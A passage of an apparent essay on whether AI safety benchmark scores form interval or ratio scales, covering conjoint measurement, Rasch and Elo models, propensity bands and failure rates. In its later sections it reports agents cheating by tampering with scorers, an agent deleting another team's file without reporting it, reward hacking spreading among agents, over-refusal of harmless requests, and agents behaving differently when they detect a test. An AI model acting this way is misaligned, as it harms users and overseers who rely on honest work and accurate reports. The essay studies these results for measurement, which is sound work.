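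Perline and colleagues checked the records of 490 released prisoners on nine yes-or-no items, such as whether they had a history of drug use, and the intelligence-test results of about 1,000 Danish military recruits. In each data set, they examined every combination of three rows and three columns and counted how often double cancellation failed when its premises held. It failed in 690 of 2,916 cases (24%) for the prisoners and 625 of 5,586 (11%) for the recruits. These counts leave out combinations in which the first two comparisons pointed in opposite directions, because such combinations can't violate the condition. Counting them as passes lowers the failure rates to 15% and 6%.

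Perline and colleagues also used a computer to search for the order-preserving change that brought each table closest to additivity. The remaining misfit was 27.1% for the prisoners and 9.5% for the recruits, where 0% is a perfect fit. The recruits' results were clearly closer to additive, but they could not tell how many violations chance alone would produce. Even a perfectly additive process will produce some violations when the rates are estimates.

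Later methods deal with this problem by estimating the true rates and allowing for error. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved one such method, tried it on simulated data and applied it to a reading test. The free software package *ConjointChecks* (2024) implements it for pass-or-fail results. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* studies how such checks perform with 250 and 1,000 test-takers. Tests of AI safety usually cover far fewer systems, so they would need repeated runs to compensate.

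A small table can also pass too easily. When the rows and columns of a three-by-three table are already in order, its nine different scores can be ranked in 42 ways, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation. If every ranking were equally likely, a table with no additive structure would pass six times out of seven. A larger table is less likely to pass by luck because it has more three-by-three combinations to check. Ten agents and ten situations give 14,400 combinations, though these overlap so much that they provide far fewer than 14,400 separate pieces of evidence.

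Larger tables have to satisfy further conditions, such as triple cancellation, which combines three premises instead of two, and longer versions of it. As Perline and colleagues note, a table can satisfy single and double cancellation without being additive. For error-free data, a computer can test all the conditions together by searching for values of f and g that put every pair of cells in the right order. If no such values exist, the table isn't additive.

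No finite table can confirm solvability or the Archimedean condition. A tester can get closer to solvability by using situations that differ in small steps, for example in the reward that a hidden instruction offers. A finely graded series of agents is harder to produce, although a developer could use versions saved at successive points in training.

Easy and impossible situations also cause problems. Suppose two agents behave acceptably in every run of an easy situation but score 90% and 70% in a hard one. This strictly violates single cancellation, which requires agents that tie in one situation to tie in all of them, but the tie may only mean that the easy situation was too easy to separate the agents. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied at the other extreme, with the worst possible score. A useful test needs situations in which every agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

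### Situations that provoke one agent and not another

Large reversals between agents are more serious than ties. Claude Opus 4.6 was much safer than Grok 4.20 with harmful requests but much less safe with hidden instructions. This reversal violates single cancellation, so no additive scale can cover these two agents in both situations, and there is no need to check double cancellation.

A tester might still find an additive scale for a narrower set of situations, such as hidden instructions that range from crude to subtle. The agents' values on that scale would measure resistance to hidden instructions, which is only part of trustworthiness. The tester would also have to choose the situations in advance, because discarding situations until no lines cross will produce a table that satisfies single cancellation, whatever the agents are like.

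Alternatively, the tester can look for a rule other than addition. Such rules appear with three or more factors. Multiplying two positive factors doesn't count as a different rule, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For example, a see-saw's turning effect is weight times distance, so it counts as an additive case.

Krantz and Tversky developed the theory of such rules, polynomial conjoint measurement, in the late 1960s. It covers rules that combine factors by addition and multiplication and use each factor once. For three factors A, P and U there are eight such rules:

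- A + P + U, in which all the factors add.
- A × P × U, in which they all multiply.
- A × (P + U), and two more rules that exchange the factors' roles.
- A + P × U, and again two more.

Each rule has its own cancellation conditions, so a tester can eliminate some rules by checking whether the order of the outcomes meets those conditions.

The rule A + P × U can describe agents whose order reverses between kinds of request. Let A be an agent's general quality, P its strictness and U the kind of request, with U = 1 for a harmful request and U = −1 for a harmless one that looks harmful. Suppose two agents both have a quality of 5, but one has a strictness of 3 and the other 1. With harmful requests, the strict agent scores 5 + 3 = 8 and the lenient one 5 + 1 = 6. With harmless requests, the strict agent scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the lenient one 5 − 1 = 4. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar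 pattern in chat models, where those that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones.

Testing this rule would require agents with every combination of quality and strictness. A developer might vary strictness by changing an agent's instructions, provided that this did not change its general quality. If the rule held, describing each agent would take two numbers, neither of which would be its trustworthiness. A buyer would also have to know which requests to expect.

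The software around an agent, its scaffold, could serve as a third factor. Luce and Suppes note that, with three or more factors, double cancellation follows from a suitably general form of single cancellation. A tester would therefore check whether changing one factor ever alters the order produced by the others. Gringras's results suggest it might, since one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score and raised Llama 4's. The two shifts add up to 35.6 points, so Claude Opus 4.6 would have ended up behind Llama 4 if it had started less than 35.6 points ahead.

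A useful scale doesn't always require addition. Narens and Luce (1986) review non-additive structures and report that measurement onto the real numbers allows only three types of scale that are rich in symmetries without being too redundant: ratio, interval and one between them. But a tester has to show that agents satisfy the axioms of a non-additive structure, because the failure of addition doesn't establish that another rule is right.

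### How close have tests of AI come?

No published study appears to have tested double cancellation on AI safety data, though suitable data may already exist. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses psychological testing methods to audit HELM Safety, a group of safety benchmarks with public results published by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

The closest work checks for additivity in a different kind of score. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) compares about 30 configurations of language models on three tasks: summarising 200 medical texts, translating 186 passages and reviewing 100 research papers. Robertson calls the configurations agents, although they only produced text. Four used standard prompts, and six varied the style or length of the answers. Fifteen gave deliberately distorted answers, for example with things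 left out, and five gave low-effort answers or random text.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether two answers came from the same configuration. A configuration's score on an item was the rate at which the judge correctly said they did, minus the rate at which it said this of answers from different configurations. Robertson averaged this difference over all the other configurations. Scores could run from −1 to 1, and a high score meant that the judge could easily tell the configuration's answers from the others'.

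Robertson then tested whether the scores were additive as they stood. For two agents i and i′ and two items j and j′, the test calculates

Δ = s(i, j) − s(i′, j) − s(i, j′) + s(i′, j′).

This is the gap between the agents on one item minus the gap on the other, and it is zero if the scores are exactly additive. Robertson sampled 20,000 such rectangles for each task and each way of transforming the scores. The table gives the size of the deviations, ignoring their sign.

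| Task | Median, raw scores | 95th percentile, raw scores | Median after probit | Median after logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.129 | 0.474 | 0.245 | 0.438 |
| Translations | 0.150 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.479 |
| Paper reviews | 0.080 | 0.580 | 0.286 | 0.588 |

Probit and logit are standard order-preserving transformations that stretch the ends of a scale.

The raw scores are roughly additive. If scores with the same spread had been drawn at random from a bell curve, the median deviation would have been about 0.42. For summaries, the median was the same with a second judge, Llama3-70b, as with the first. But one rectangle in twenty had a deviation of about 0.5 or more, which is large on a scale only 2 units long.

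Robertson concludes that the raw scores are more additive than the transformed ones, but the comparison partly reflects a change of units. The logit transform at least doubles every difference between these scores, so deviations from additivity would also at least double even if the pattern were just as regular. When Robertson used additive models to predict scores that had been held back, the typical errors were almost identical: 0.121 for raw scores, 0.122 for probit and 0.123 for logit.

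The rectangle test also differs from conjoint measurement in that it checks whether the scores themselves are additive, not whether an order-preserving change could make them so. The corrected table of three agents fails the test, because agent 2 leads agent 1 by 15 points in situation 1 and by only 5 in situation 3. Yet an order-preserving change makes that table additive. Conversely, scores that deviate only slightly from additivity can still violate double cancellation if some of them are close together. Robertson needed only approximate additivity, because the aim was to predict a full table of scores from about a third of the evaluations.

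Robertson's scores are only loosely connected to trustworthiness. They separated the four standard configurations from the 15 distorted ones very well on summaries (0.967, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but much less well on paper reviews (0.646). A configuration could also be easy to recognise because it is consistently harmful. Robertson expects strong interactions between agents and items to be rare for general-purpose language models. Such interactions would break additivity, and the reversal between Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 is a reason to expect them more often in safety tests.

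## Do statistical models of test results give equal intervals?

Testers rarely check the cancellation axioms before they put AI systems on a scale. They usually fit a latent-trait model to the systems' results, as Epoch AI does for its capabilities index, and treat the fitted positions as an interval scale. The person who fits the model chooses the curve that links a system's position to its chance of success, and that choice partly determines whether equal gaps between positions represent equal amounts of anything.

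### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. Each agent has a position θ, each test item has a difficulty b, and the agent's probability of passing the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

An agent whose position equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Taking logarithms gives

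ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b,

so the agent and the item contribute separately, as additive conjoint measurement requires. The table gives the pass rates for three invented agents and two items.

| | Easier item (difficulty 0) | Harder item (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent K (position 0) | 50% | 27% |
| Agent L (position 1) | 73% | 50% |
| Agent M (position 2) | 88% | 73% |

Each step up in position multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.72, on both items. The comparison between two agents is therefore the same whichever item a tester uses, a property Rasch called "specific objectivity". The steps are not equal in percentage points, however. On the easier item, the step from K to L adds 23 points and the step from L to M adds 15.

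The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a slope a, which psychologists call its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Epoch AI uses this form. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. An agent at −1 passes the steep item 12% of the time and the shallow one 38%, while an agent at 1 passes them 88% and 62% of the time. The steep item is harder than the shallow one for the weak agent but easier for the strong agent, which violates single cancellation. So when slopes differ in this way, the pass rates are not additive, even though every agent has a single position. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal slopes on all eight of their safety benchmarks.

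The slopes also affect how much each success counts. Perline and colleagues point out that the Rasch model is the only one in which the total score contains all the information in the results about a person's ability, so two agents that each pass 80 of the same 100 tests get the same position, whichever 20 they fail. In the two-parameter model, a pass on a steep item counts for more than a pass on a shallow one. If the slopes are estimated from the systems being compared, adding new systems can change these weights and therefore the positions of the existing systems.

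### Why the positions look like an interval scale

As with Epoch AI's index, test results don't fix the zero or the unit of a two-parameter model. The zero and unit of an interval scale are also arbitrary, so the fitting software's output looks like an interval scale.

But this reasoning keeps the curve fixed. Suppose we replace every position and difficulty with its cube, so that agents K, L and M are now at 0, 1 and 8, and use a curve that takes cube roots before it subtracts. For agent M and the harder item, the cube roots are 2 and 1, so the difference is still 1 and the predicted pass rate is still 73%. All the other predictions also stay the same, so no test result could favour one version over the other. But the two steps between agents are equal in the first version, while in the second the step from L to M is seven times the step from K to L.

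The same thing can happen with the size of wooden cubes. Cubes with sides of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres have volumes of 1, 8 and 27 cubic centimetres. Both sets of numbers rank the cubes correctly, but only the side lengths have equal steps, and "size" could mean either.

A defender of the Rasch model could reply that the version with cube roots is artificial, because success no longer depends on the difference between position and difficulty. This reply has some force. If a single curve, applied to differences, fits a rich enough range of agents and items, the uniqueness theorem for additive conjoint measurement permits only the changes that an interval scale permits. Equal intervals then rest on an empirical claim, that some transformation makes the pass rates additive, and on a decision to represent the result by subtraction. That decision is partly a convention. If we write φ for e^θ and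 δ for e^b, the Rasch formula becomes

P = φ / (φ + δ),

which is even shorter. It puts the three agents at 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and success now depends on the ratio of position to difficulty.

Whether the intervals are equal also depends on the shape of the curve. Perline and colleagues note that conjoint measurement doesn't specify which transformation to use, and that test theorists have considered both the logistic curve and one based on the normal distribution. The two are similar in the middle and differ at the ends. Suppose five agents pass an item 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% of the time. On the logistic curve they are equally spaced. On the normal curve, the steps shrink from 0.62 to 0.56, 0.49 and 0.43, so the last is about 70% of the first. With many items of different difficulty, researchers could in principle tell from the data which curve is right, because pass rates that are additive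 under one are not additive under the other. But the curves differ most where agents almost always succeed, which is likely to be the region of any agent that people would trust with their accounts. Measuring small differences there takes a great many runs.

Early thermometers raised a similar problem. *Measurement and Mind*, a critique of measurement in psychology, recounts how the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave owned two thermometers made by Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, one filled with mercury and the other with alcohol. They had the same fixed points but gave different readings, because the two liquids expand differently as they warm. Boerhaave would have needed a thermometer he already knew to be right to find out which liquid expanded evenly.

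Epoch AI's index also has two fixed points, at 130 and 150. A different curve could keep both points but move a model from 140 to 135 without changing any predicted score.

### Is quantity an assumption or a finding?

Perline and colleagues wrote their 1979 paper partly to answer the complaint that conjoint measurement had no practical use. The psychologist Norman Cliff had said that one striking empirical example would do most to convince psychologists of its value. Perline and colleagues offered the Rasch model as such an example, since they regard it as a form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance.

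Their two data sets, on released prisoners and military recruits, gave this view some support. They used a computer to search for the most nearly additive version of each table, without assuming a logistic curve. The positions this search gave people correlated with the Rasch positions at 0.997 for the prisoners and 0.990 for the recruits, so the logistic curve was very close to the best available.

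A good overall fit is weak evidence of equal intervals, because the best-fitting curve may still fit poorly in ways the overall test misses. The prisoners' data passed the Rasch model's overall test of fit, although double cancellation had failed in 24% of the testable cases. The fit was even slightly better than chance should allow. A more detailed test, comparing low scorers with high scorers, found that six of the nine items did not have a stable difficulty. An additive scale also requires people and items to share a unit. Perline and colleagues found that the units for people and items agreed for the recruits (0.93 and 0.92) but not for the prisoners (0.86 and 0.72).

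Some supporters of the Rasch model make a much stronger claim. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* presents the model as the necessary and sufficient means of turning ordinal counts into linear measures. Researchers in this tradition treat a poor fit as a fault in the test. *Educational assessment without numbers* (2024) describes how they delete or change items until the model fits well enough. This is reasonable if the deleted items were badly written, but the resulting fit doesn't show that the attribute is a quantity. Deleting items could also be dangerous when testing agents, because the items that fit worst might be the ones on which a generally careful agent does something terrible.

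The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that this is backwards. Whether an attribute is a quantity is, he argues, an empirical hypothesis, and psychologists have assumed the answer instead of testing it. He uses the term "psychometricians' fallacy" for concluding that an attribute has equal units because people can be ranked on it. One of his examples is a scale of the seriousness of crimes, which L. L. Thurstone built from a 1927 study that asked people which of two crimes was more serious. According to *Educational assessment without numbers*, Michell reanalysed the data and concluded that either the seriousness of crimes is not a quantity or some other part of Thurstone's theory is false.

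Michell also described a problem he calls the Rasch paradox. In the Rasch model, we estimate the distance between agents from the randomness in their results. Suppose two agents at 0 and 1 attempt an item with a difficulty of 0.5. They pass it 38% and 62% of the time, and those rates tell us how far apart they are. Now suppose we raise the slope to 20, which removes nearly all the randomness. The first agent almost never passes and the second almost always does, and the results would look much the same if the second agent were at 0.9. We can still see which agent is better but can hardly tell by how much. Reducing the noise in a physical measurement normally makes it more informative, but here it removes the evidence for equal intervals.

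The paradox matters in practice for AI because a developer can reduce the randomness in an agent's output. But it is less damaging for AI than for people, because if an agent fails 38% of the time in a given situation, that rate is a fact about the agent that matters to its users.

Other writers disagree about how the two theories are related. Andrew Kyngdon objected that the Rasch model isn't conjoint measurement, because conjoint measurement starts from observable relations, while the Rasch model starts from probabilities, which are already numbers. Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten defended the connection by applying the axioms to the probabilities themselves. Borsboom has also argued that Michell's is a fair criticism of classical test theory, an older approach that defines a person's true score as their expected score on the test. Data can contradict a latent-trait model, but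 no data could contradict that definition. Elina Vessonen considers representational theory and psychometrics complementary, because the first clarifies what it would mean for numbers to represent an attribute and the second supplies methods for working with real data.

Kyngdon's objection is weaker for agents than for people, because researchers can observe the order of an agent's success rates by running it repeatedly. Borsboom is right that latent-trait models can fail, but this answers Michell only if researchers run tests that would detect the failure. The usual test of fit did not detect it in the prisoners' data. Vessonen's division of labour seems the most useful of these views for AI safety, where researchers have adopted the statistical models without the axioms.

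Some papers take intermediate positions. *Measurement and Mind* accepts that the numbers Rasch scaling produces are on an interval scale, but argues that they carry only ordinal information about the psychological attribute. *on measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the choice between ordinal and interval is too coarse to guide measurement well. For example, the small table that satisfied double cancellation ranked the gaps between three agents but did not fix their ratio.

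### The hypothesis tested on people

In 2014, Domingue tested this on data from a reading test that its designers had intended to have equal intervals. The method estimates the probability that people at each level pass each item, while forcing the estimates to obey the cancellation axioms. If the observed pass rates differ from these estimates by more than chance can explain, the axioms are probably false for that test. According to *Educational assessment without numbers*, the result made it "highly implausible" that reading proficiency, as the test assessed it, was a quantity. In a 2012 dissertation, Domingue also found that an existing scale did not satisfy the axioms under the improved version of the method, though it had seemed to satisfy them under an earlier version.

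Other tests have had mixed results. *Educational assessment without numbers* also describes work by Scharaschkin, who found that a physics test for school-leavers did not support equal intervals, while a similar economics test was roughly consistent with them. Apparently nobody can tell in advance whether a test will support them.

Unequal intervals may not matter much in practice. Domingue simulated comparisons of schools and of educational interventions with a distorted scale and found that the distortion had small effects. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, was more worried about judging schools and teachers by their pupils' progress. Unless a five-point gain means the same amount of learning everywhere on the scale, conclusions about which group gained more depend on arbitrary choices of scaling. He adds that it is hard to confirm that pupils and test items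 have the additive structure that equal intervals require. Both can be right, because a distortion too small to affect most comparisons can still reverse a close one.

*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* found that a check like Domingue's often missed simulated violations with 250 test-takers but worked quite consistently with 1,000. The main analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered 134 chat models, so passing such a check would have been weak evidence of equal intervals.

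### Ratings from paired comparisons

Instead of giving agents a test, people sometimes compare two at a time and turn the results into ratings. The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, both use the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))),

where u_A and u_B are the two ratings, up to a choice of unit. This is the Rasch formula with the item replaced by an opponent, so the question about equal intervals is the same.

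If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1, and multiplying the two odds gives A odds of 9 to 1 against C. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the first two gaps are 191 points each and the gap between A and C is 382.

Suppose A beats C only 80% of the time. The three agents still have a clear order, but no ratings can reproduce all three results. If each pair meets equally often, the best-fitting ratings predict 70% for A against B, 70% for B against C and 85% for A against C, so every prediction is off by about five percentage points.

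The order can also be wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats both others and player 2 beats player 3. If player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3, Elo ranks player 2 first. It predicts that player 2 will win 61% of games against player 1, when the true figure is 45%. This happens because Elo ranks players by their average results when all pairs play equally often, and player 2 averages 70% while player 1 averages 55%.

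Without player 3, player 1 would rank first again. So a developer could change the order of two agents on a leaderboard by entering a third, very weak agent that one of them beats more heavily than the other does.

Bertrand and colleagues proposed giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. Their model multiplies the difference between two players' strengths by both players' consistencies, so a highly consistent player beats weaker players more often and loses to stronger ones more often. This ranks the three players correctly. The researchers then used 80% of the results from a collection of games played by computers to predict the other 20%. On average, their method had smaller errors than Elo, especially for games known to contain cycles.

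They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of the strategy game StarCraft II. Using pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, they found chess to be fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times. Real games often mix an overall order with cycles. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work that compares such games to a spinning top, because cycles are most common among players of medium skill and rare among the best and worst. These results are a few years old and concern games, so they don't establish how well Elo ratings describe AI agents today, but they do show that a clear order among players is not enough to give differences between Elo ratings a fixed meaning.

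### When too much is as bad as too little

All the models described so far assume that a higher position never reduces an agent's chance of success. This makes sense for a capability such as arithmetic, but not for a tendency such as caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and model them with an ideal band. An agent is likely to succeed on an item if the agent's position lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and likely to fail otherwise.

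The formula multiplies two logistic curves, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper limit. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

Here r is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted slope, which is steeper for narrow bands. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability of success 100% in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope keeps it close to 50% at either limit. If one limit moves to infinity, the formula becomes the two-parameter model, so a capability is a propensity whose band has no upper limit.

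Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the model with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best bet. A reckless agent takes the third, and an overcautious one takes the first. On a scale where higher means more averse to risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, the formula gives these chances of success:

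| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best choice | 4% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 4% |

The researchers tested the statistical model on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. With help from AI tools, they wrote roughly 350 multiple-choice questions for each. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band, using written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. Twelve AI models answered the questions. Ten were open-weight models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each AI model answered once with no instruction and also under seven instructions that ranged from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other.

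The measured positions mostly followed the instructions. Of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, 37 had a correlation of at least 0.9 between the instructed level and the measured one. Most of the exceptions were on extraversion, where the correlation for NVIDIA's Nemotron was only 0.12. Models also differed without instructions. The small model Llama 3.2 scored as extremely risk-seeking (−2.79) and Llama 3.3 as somewhat risk-averse (0.78).

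Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text provided, so a model that always offered an answer would do badly. Their predictor already used 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands. Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised its accuracy from about 0.68 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, adding bands for three propensities improved predictions by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, and by almost nothing when it had. Propensities therefore improve predictions only slightly for question-answering. The researchers expect them to matter more for agents that work on long tasks or interact with people.

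None of this establishes equal intervals. For Llama 3.3, the correlation between instructed and measured risk aversion was 0.98, but changing the instruction by one level moved the measured position by anything from 0.06 to 1.86. Either the instructions or the scale was unevenly spaced, and a high correlation doesn't show which. The spacing of the scale also comes from the seven written levels. If the gap between a strong bias and an extreme one is three times the gap between a mild bias and a strong one, numbering them 1, 2 and 3 distorts every band that has a limit among those levels.

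The follow-up *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, competitiveness and need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. One level is a large error on a seven-level scale. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the questions to measure any AI system. Each question also tests for a bias in only one direction, so finding both limits of an ideal band requires combining questions that test for each direction.

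### Why a higher position need not mean more trustworthy

In the risk example, the agents at −3 and 1 both make the best choice 54% of the time. If this were the only kind of question, a model that assumes higher is always better would give them the same position. But one agent is almost reckless and the other is almost too cautious, so they will behave very differently in other situations.

Suppose a second task requires more caution, with a band from −1 to 3. The table gives the chances of success for three agents.

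| Risk aversion | First task (band −3 to 1) | Second task (band −1 to 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 54% | 77% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 54% | 100% | 77% |

The agent at −1 is the most trustworthy for the first task, and the agent at 1 for the second. The agent at 0 is best for an even mix, but if nine tasks in ten are of the first kind, the agent at −1 is ahead, by 95% to 90%. This would be true even if risk aversion were measured on a perfect interval scale. The scale would measure how far apart the agents are in caution, but a buyer would still need to know the tasks to decide which agent to rely on.

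The same reasoning may explain why strict chat models did well on some of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' benchmarks and badly on another. A model must be strict enough to refuse harmful requests, but not so strict that it refuses harmless requests that only look harmful. If a developer keeps making a lax agent stricter, its results on the harmful requests will at first improve with few extra refusals of harmless ones. Beyond some point, the agent will gain almost nothing on the harmful requests and refuse more and more of the harmless ones, even though its position on a strictness scale continues to rise.

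## Do failure rates and expected harm give a ratio scale?

A failure rate avoids the main difficulty with latent-trait models because nobody has to choose a curve, a zero or a unit. Failure rates are therefore the strongest candidate for measuring trustworthiness as a quantity. A failure rate counts all failures equally, but expected harm can correct for that by weighting each failure by its severity.

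### What "five times as often" means

The security startup Gray Swan publishes rates of this kind. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

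| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, in 4.1% of runs compared with 0.8%. This comparison is meaningful in the technical sense, because a share of runs is on an absolute scale, but it may be imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. If the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 is similar, its true rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to about 10 times GPT-6.2 Astra's measured rate, even before we allow for error in that rate.

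Claude Fable 5.2 is five times less trustworthy only if trustworthiness is inversely proportional to the cheating rate, and the counts fit other relationships equally well. The table shows four ways to compare the two models that cheated least with each other, and the two that cheated most with each other.

| Comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
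| Difference in cheating rates | 3.3 points | 11.9 points |
| Ratio of cheating rates | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Ratio of rates of honest runs | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Difference in log-odds of cheating | 1.67 | 0.49 |

The Rasch model uses a log-odds scale, which converts a rate p to ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, 0.8% becomes −4.82 and 4.1% becomes −3.15, a difference of 1.67. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is more than three times the gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in log-odds, but less than a third of it in percentage points. Both scales use the same counts and put the four models in the same order, so we could not find out which gap in trustworthiness is larger by running more tests.

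The right comparison depends on what a user wants to know. Over 1,000 tasks like these, choosing Claude Fable 5.2 instead of GPT-6.2 Astra would mean about 33 more cheats, and choosing Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Grok 4.7 would mean about 119 more. But a user who wants long stretches of honest work would care more about the first choice, because GPT-6.2 Astra cheats about once in 125 runs and Claude Fable 5.2 once in 24, while the other two cheat in at least half their runs.

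Even the ratio of five depends on how many runs we consider together. If runs are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 33% chance of cheating at least once in 50 runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 has an 88% chance, which is 2.7 times as high. The logarithmic measure of unreliability gives a ratio of 5.2 for any number of runs, but it still measures only how often an agent fails.

### How the scenarios affect the rate

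Suppose Gray Swan added 25 scenarios so tempting that every agent always cheated. Without any change in the agents, the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would rise to 50.4% and 52.05%, so Fable would cheat 1.03 times as often as Astra instead of five times as often. If Gray Swan instead added 25 scenarios in which no agent ever cheated, the ratio between the two rates would stay the same but the difference would halve, again without any change in the agents.

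The average can also hide where an agent fails. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 4% rate as an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A user who can avoid that one kind of task could rely on the first agent completely, but could not avoid the second agent's failures this way.

An agent's failure rate on a single task can change with its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their work and knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted still cheated,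 compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen only an empty record. A failure rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for the same agents in a team.

Other kinds of failure need their own rates. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on Gray Swan's results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers, with failure rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, but Gemini 4 models cheated at rates between 8.0% and 19.5%.

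One remedy is to weight the scenarios by how often they occur in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse each kind of harmful request by that kind's share of real requests. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and hateful or toxic content 0.14%. Multiplying gives about 1.1 failures on self-harm and 6.9 on hateful or toxic content per 100,000 requests. The failure rate for hateful or toxic content was 2.2 times the rate for self-harm before weighting and about six times after.

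The weighted rates have a clearer meaning, but they apply only to users with the same mix of requests, and only if the model handles real requests of each kind the way it handles the test requests.

### When testers see no failures

An agent that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If an agent's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it completes 300 independent runs without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if testers see no failures in 300 runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

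Ratios of observed failure rates are useless when agents fail in few or none of their test runs. If one agent fails in none of 300 runs and another in three, the second has failed infinitely many times as often, although their true rates might be equal. Two agents that each failed in none of 300 runs could also have very different true rates, such as one in 200 and one in a million.

Repeating the same scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent never cheats in 25 scenarios, however often testers repeat them. If the scenarios are a random sample of the tasks it will meet, it could still always cheat on as many as 11% of those tasks. More repeats would make the rates for the 25 scenarios more precise, but only new scenarios could lower that 11%.

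Agents can also behave differently in tests than in use. Testers often choose situations that give an agent an opportunity to misbehave, and such situations may be rarer in ordinary work. An agent may behave better if it notices signs of a test, or take more risks if it concludes that nothing around it is real. The failure rate in tests can therefore be higher or lower than the rate in use.

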